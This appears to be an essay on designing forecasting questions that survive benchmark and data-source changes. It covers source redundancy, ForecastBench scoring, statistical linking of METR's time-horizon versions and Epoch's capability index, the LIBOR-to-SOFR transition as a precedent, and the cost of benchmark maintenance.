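Several sources offer protection only if the criteria combine them sensibly. Suppose three sources each have a 10% chance of disappearing before a question resolves, and their closures are unrelated. If the resolver uses the first one still available, all of them fail only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If the criteria require a figure from every source, the chance of a problem is

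1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Sources often fail together. One government shutdown can stop three statistics from the same government, and three websites may all copy Arena's figures. A single backup source with its own data therefore protects a question better than several that copy the original.

Question writers can also ask a separate question about each source. Gil gives the example of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which asked forecasters about several measurable signs of a broader development. If one source fails, the other questions still resolve. Readers can also see whether the answers support the same conclusion, which a single combined verdict would hide. But forecasters have limited time, and may give each question less thought or skip some.

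*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models predict future events. Its questions come from four forecasting platforms and five collections of data, including US economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. Every two weeks, the benchmark releases 1,000 questions, with an equal number from each of the nine sources.

Sampling equally from each source keeps any one of them from dominating. By the paper's count, ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests, supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 available questions, about half. With equal sampling it provides about a ninth of each set, so losing it would do much less damage. But the sources are not fully independent, because platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket may ask about the same event.

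ForecastBench resolves questions from datasets to the latest available value and recalculates its leaderboard every night, so answers can change when the data are revised. One type of question asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% from the current month. If the starting figure is 50 and ACLED first reports 56 protests for the later month, the answer is Yes. If ACLED then removes two duplicate reports, the count falls to 54 and the answer becomes No. The Brier score for a forecast of 80% would worsen from 0.04 to 0.64.

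This rule suits a research benchmark because the scores become more accurate as the data improve. It would work badly for a betting market, since winners could never be sure of keeping their money. It also applies the most recent method, so if ACLED started counting smaller protests, the new figures might measure something different from what forecasters were asked to predict.

Until a forecasting platform resolves a question, Karger and colleagues also give each forecast in ForecastBench a temporary score by comparing it with the crowd's forecast from the previous day. If the crowd was at 60%, a forecast of 70% would receive (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. This lets researchers compare models years before a long-term question resolves, but it rewards agreement with the crowd. A model that was right when the crowd was wrong gets credit only after the platform resolves the question.

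## Connecting old and new versions of a measurement

A question's criteria can name "METR's successor version" as a substitute, but a resolver can use the new figure only if somebody knows how it compares with the old one. Linking two versions means estimating which score on one corresponds to a given score on the other. Maintainers are best placed to do this because they have both versions and, for a while, access to models that can be run on both.

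### What to do before retiring a version

A maintainer who wants a series to last should number each version, then freeze its questions, scoring program, test software and statistical method, since METR changed all of these in 2026 and its figures changed. METR follows most of this practice, but it should have given its March correction its own version number.

Raw results are worth keeping because nobody can recalculate a total score without them. METR made the March correction without running any model again, by fitting a different curve to the passes and failures it already had. Results on individual problems also let people compare models on the problems that two versions share. Epoch's revision of FrontierMath, for example, left 203 of the 350 problems unchanged. Anyone with each model's results on those 203 could directly compare models tested before and after the revision, although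 the scores would not be the ones reported for either version.

The most useful step is a parallel run, in which the maintainer runs both versions on the same models before retiring the old one. When METR changed its tasks and its software together, it ran three models on all four combinations. These are the estimated time horizons for GPT-4o:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
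| New tasks | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Changing the software first lowers the estimate by about three minutes, and then changing the tasks lowers it by one more. In the opposite order, changing the tasks lowers it by three minutes and changing the software by one. Whichever change comes first seems to cause most of the drop, which a reader could not tell from the first and last figures alone.

A maintainer should do parallel runs promptly, because AI companies withdraw old models. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before the model became unavailable, but only with the old software. The model's estimate of 3.5 minutes under version 1.1 therefore mixes the two versions. Models with downloadable weights stay available, so the parallel runs should include several of them, from weak to strong.

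### Two designs from educational testing

Exam boards write new questions every year but want a mark to mean the same thing each time. They link exams in two main ways. Either the same people sit both exams, or different people sit each exam but some questions appear in both.

Suppose last year's class averaged 70% on the old exam and this year's averages 60% on the new one. If both classes got 65% on the shared questions, they are probably equally able and the new exam is harder, so 60% on it corresponds to about 70% on the old one. If this year's class got only 55% on the shared questions, weaker students would explain much of the drop.

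Both designs assume that the two exams measure the same thing. If the new exam adds essays, the right conversion for a student depends on how well that student writes. Exam boards can check this assumption by calculating the conversion separately for different groups of students. A benchmark's maintainer could do the same for different companies' models.

Giving both versions of a test to the same test-takers is easier with AI models than with people, because a model with fixed weights does not get tired or learn from the first version. Linking the versions through shared questions is harder, because those questions may leak into training data. Newer models then do better on the shared questions than their ability warrants, and the link makes the new questions look harder than they are.

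Few AI benchmarks get this kind of treatment. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* says that people often design benchmarks "without formal notions of validity, reliability, or calibration".

### Linking METR's two versions

METR's revision allows both designs because METR tested 14 models under both versions and kept 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged in version 1.1. The calculations below use the seven models for which METR's announcement gives both old and new estimates.

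The simplest link would be one conversion factor. For each model, divide the new estimate by the old one, then take the geometric mean:

- Five models from 2025: (1.11 × 1.55 × 1.29 × 1.17 × 1.07)^(1/5) ≈ 1.23
- Two versions of GPT-4: (0.42 × 0.65)^(1/2) ≈ 0.52

Both groups changed more than the combined factor of 0.96 for all seven suggests, so no single factor can convert the series.

A better link lets the factor grow with the horizon. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the seven pairs gives, in minutes,

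new ≈ 0.346 × old^1.261

The formula lowers horizons below about an hour and raises longer ones. GPT-4o can be used to test it, because METR measured that model under both versions and it is not one of the seven. The formula converts GPT-4o's 9.2 minutes to 5.7, close to the measured 5. It is less accurate for the longest horizons, giving Claude Opus 4.5 439 minutes instead of the measured 320. It also has no data between 8.5 and 56 minutes, and much of that gap is in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length is a weak indicator of difficulty.

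The link is precise enough for some questions. METR's announcement lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes under version 1.0 but gives no estimate under version 1.1. The formula gives about 230 minutes, and the five individual factors from 2025 give estimates from 185 to 268 minutes. A resolver could be fairly confident that the model would pass three hours under version 1.1, but could not tell whether it would pass four.

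### METR's stitched trend

For its trend since 2019, METR used unconverted version 1.0 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and version 1.1 estimates for later models. In effect, it assumed a conversion factor of 1 for those three, although the estimates for the next models in the series, the two versions of GPT-4, fell by about half under version 1.1.

The trend rises from two seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes over nearly seven years, which is about 13 doublings. If GPT-2's time had also fallen by half, the same period would contain about 14 doublings, and the doubling time would be roughly 183 days instead of 197, a small change for a trend this long.

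METR's assumption may also be better for GPT-2 than for GPT-4. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, one of METR's existing collections, while GPT-2's two-second horizon depends mostly on a separate set of very short tasks. The stitched trend therefore describes long-run growth reasonably well, but its doubling time is weak evidence that the revision made no difference, because three of its earliest points could not change.

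The November update will also need a link to the version 1.1 series. Kinniment and colleagues include a modelling method called MCI alongside the time horizon. Before using MCI to continue the series, a resolver should check that METR applied it to some of the same models or tasks.

### The item-response model behind Epoch's index

Exam designers developed item response theory to compare students who took different exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the right and wrong answers. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) adapted it by treating AI systems as the students and problems as the questions. Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR's time horizon is a related method that uses human working time as a proxy for difficulty.

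The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the theory to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI uses it to combine 41 of them into one scale of general capability. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's methodology page lists WeirdML and ARC-AGI with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

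An invented example shows how Epoch can stop using a benchmark without breaking the series. Benchmark A, which has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, is close to saturation, and Benchmark B is new.

1. An older model scores 73% on A, which puts its capability at 150.
2. The same model scores 27% on B. If B's slope is also 0.1, its difficulty must be 160.
3. A newer model takes only B and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 170.

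The formula also predicts that the newer model would score 95% on A, so nobody has to run that model on A. A's results stay in the data because they still determine the position of the older models.

This calculation has to assume B's slope, because one shared model isn't enough to estimate it. If the slope were 0.2, the same two scores on B would give B a difficulty of 155 and the newer model a capability of 160, so the gain over the older model would be 10 points instead of 20. To estimate the slope, a maintainer needs several shared models with different abilities, and more if the scores are noisy.

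*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of its 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

### Where the index fails

New benchmarks are the hardest to link, although maintainers need those links most. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a large difference in ability changes the score very little. For this reason, Ho and colleagues thought their estimates for the hardest benchmarks were probably too high. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each test's range.

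The formula also gives each model a single ability. Claude models did better than it predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. If Epoch replaced a programming benchmark with one about images, Claude's measured capability could fall without any change in the models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test-taker four abilities, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. This may describe the scores better, but estimating four abilities takes more data than estimating one, and anyone writing a forecasting question would have to specify which ability to use.

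A deeper objection is that benchmark scores may only rank models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a small step in score could reflect a huge gain in real ability, or a large step a tiny one. Linking old and new versions can't solve this. If the argument is right, forecasters can still ask which model leads the index, but the answer to whether progress has doubled in speed depends on how Epoch spaced the scale.

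Epoch sets the index's scale partly by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placing every other model relative to these two. It re-estimates the index when new results arrive, so an old model's score can change even if that model isn't retested. Epoch has also changed its method, from the least-squares fit in the 2025 paper to a Bayesian one. A question about the index therefore needs to specify the date on which the score will be read, just as a question about revised economic data does.

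Two organizations can also use the same formula and get scores that can't be compared. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's measurement with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to a page of notes on Epoch AI, the internal and public data overlap too little to compare Anthropic's scores with Epoch's.

Ho and colleagues also linked their scale to METR's, with a formula that accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons:

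time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

On the paper's original scale, GPT-5's capability score of 2.65 converts to 181 minutes, which is between METR's two estimates of 138 and 214. Claude Opus 4's score of 2.26 converts to 43 minutes, half of METR's lower estimate. The conversion is therefore useful for a long trend but can be far off for an individual model.

Converted horizons can be even less accurate for a different kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons converted from Epoch's index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of office work, but it doesn't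 show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The companies' tasks are messier, so the two sets of tasks don't meet the basic condition for linking.

### How LIBOR contracts moved to a new rate

The replacement of LIBOR is a well-developed precedent for changing a measurement that existing contracts depend on. LIBOR was an interest rate based on what large banks said it would cost them to borrow from each other. Loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars referred to it. Regulators decided to end it because banks had manipulated the figures they submitted and were making few of the loans it described. Banks stopped submitting figures for the main US dollar rates after 30 June 2023.

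SOFR, which measures the cost of overnight loans secured by US government debt, replaced LIBOR in dollar contracts. It is usually lower than LIBOR, which included the risk that a bank would fail to repay. Simply swapping one rate for the other would have moved money from lenders to borrowers.

The derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, therefore wrote a fallback clause that adds a fixed spread:

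replacement rate = SOFR, compounded over the period + median difference between the two rates over five years

For three-month dollar LIBOR, the spread was 0.26161 percentage points. If SOFR compounded to 5%, the contract paid 5.26161%. ISDA used a median so that a short market panic, such as the one in March 2020, would have little effect on payments in later years.

SOFR was only three years old when the spread became final in March 2021. The five-year comparison was possible because the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had used older transaction records to calculate what the rate would have been before its launch. The maintainer of an AI evaluation can do something similar by running an old model on a new test, if the model still exists.

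The LIBOR method worked because the two rates had more than a thousand days in common, used the same unit and usually differed only slightly. METR's versions have only 14 models in common, and the difference between versions varies with the strength of the model. For the seven models in the announcement, the median ratio of new to old estimates is 1.11. Multiplying by that ratio would convert the old estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 9.4, but METR's new estimate was 3.6.

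AI benchmarks also change at the high end of the capability range, which matters most to forecasters. They usually want to know about models stronger than any in the parallel run, so they have to extrapolate the conversion beyond the data from that run. A bank, by contrast, could reasonably expect future interest rates to resemble those of the past five years.

The timing of the LIBOR clause is easier to copy than its arithmetic. ISDA settled the formula before either side of a contract could know how much it would gain or lose in a given month. A maintainer could likewise publish a conversion between the old and new versions before the next important model comes out, so that forecasters would at least know that nobody had chosen it to produce a particular answer.

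### Who pays for maintenance

METR relies on donations and tested Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic (METR, 2026). This protects its independence but limits how much it can do. METR warns on its time horizon page that it may skip some models because of limited capacity. Skipping models leaves fewer that could connect two versions of a measurement.

Creating new tasks is another expense. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asks why METR had added so few and calls for tasks that take people 16 hours to five days.

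Human time is probably part of the answer. METR typically has about four people attempt a task. Suppose each earns $100 an hour:

- A one-hour task costs 4 × 1 × $100 = $400.
- A task of five eight-hour days costs 4 × 40 × $100 = $16,000.

Fifty of the longer tasks would cost $800,000, excluding design. The cost also rises with the models' time horizons. If the best models' horizons grow almost sevenfold in a year, as they did in version 1.1's trend since 2023, the human time needed to measure a task of that length grows by the same factor. METR has kept the cost down by estimating the human times for most of its longest tasks, but this makes the links between versions less reliable for those tasks, where forecasters need them most.

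Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind Epoch's index, and two of the paper's five authors worked there. Epoch says the index is an independent product over which it has full rights, and it publishes the code. Outsiders can therefore check whether the formula favours Google's models, but they would find it harder to judge whether the choice of benchmarks does.

Parallel runs cost less than building tests but are still expensive for a small organisation. ARC Prize's best run of GPT-6 Astra in its standard setup cost $26,098. At that price, running seven models on one extra version would cost about $183,000. A platform with an important question could instead pay to run only two or three models with scores near the question's threshold, where the conversion could change the answer.
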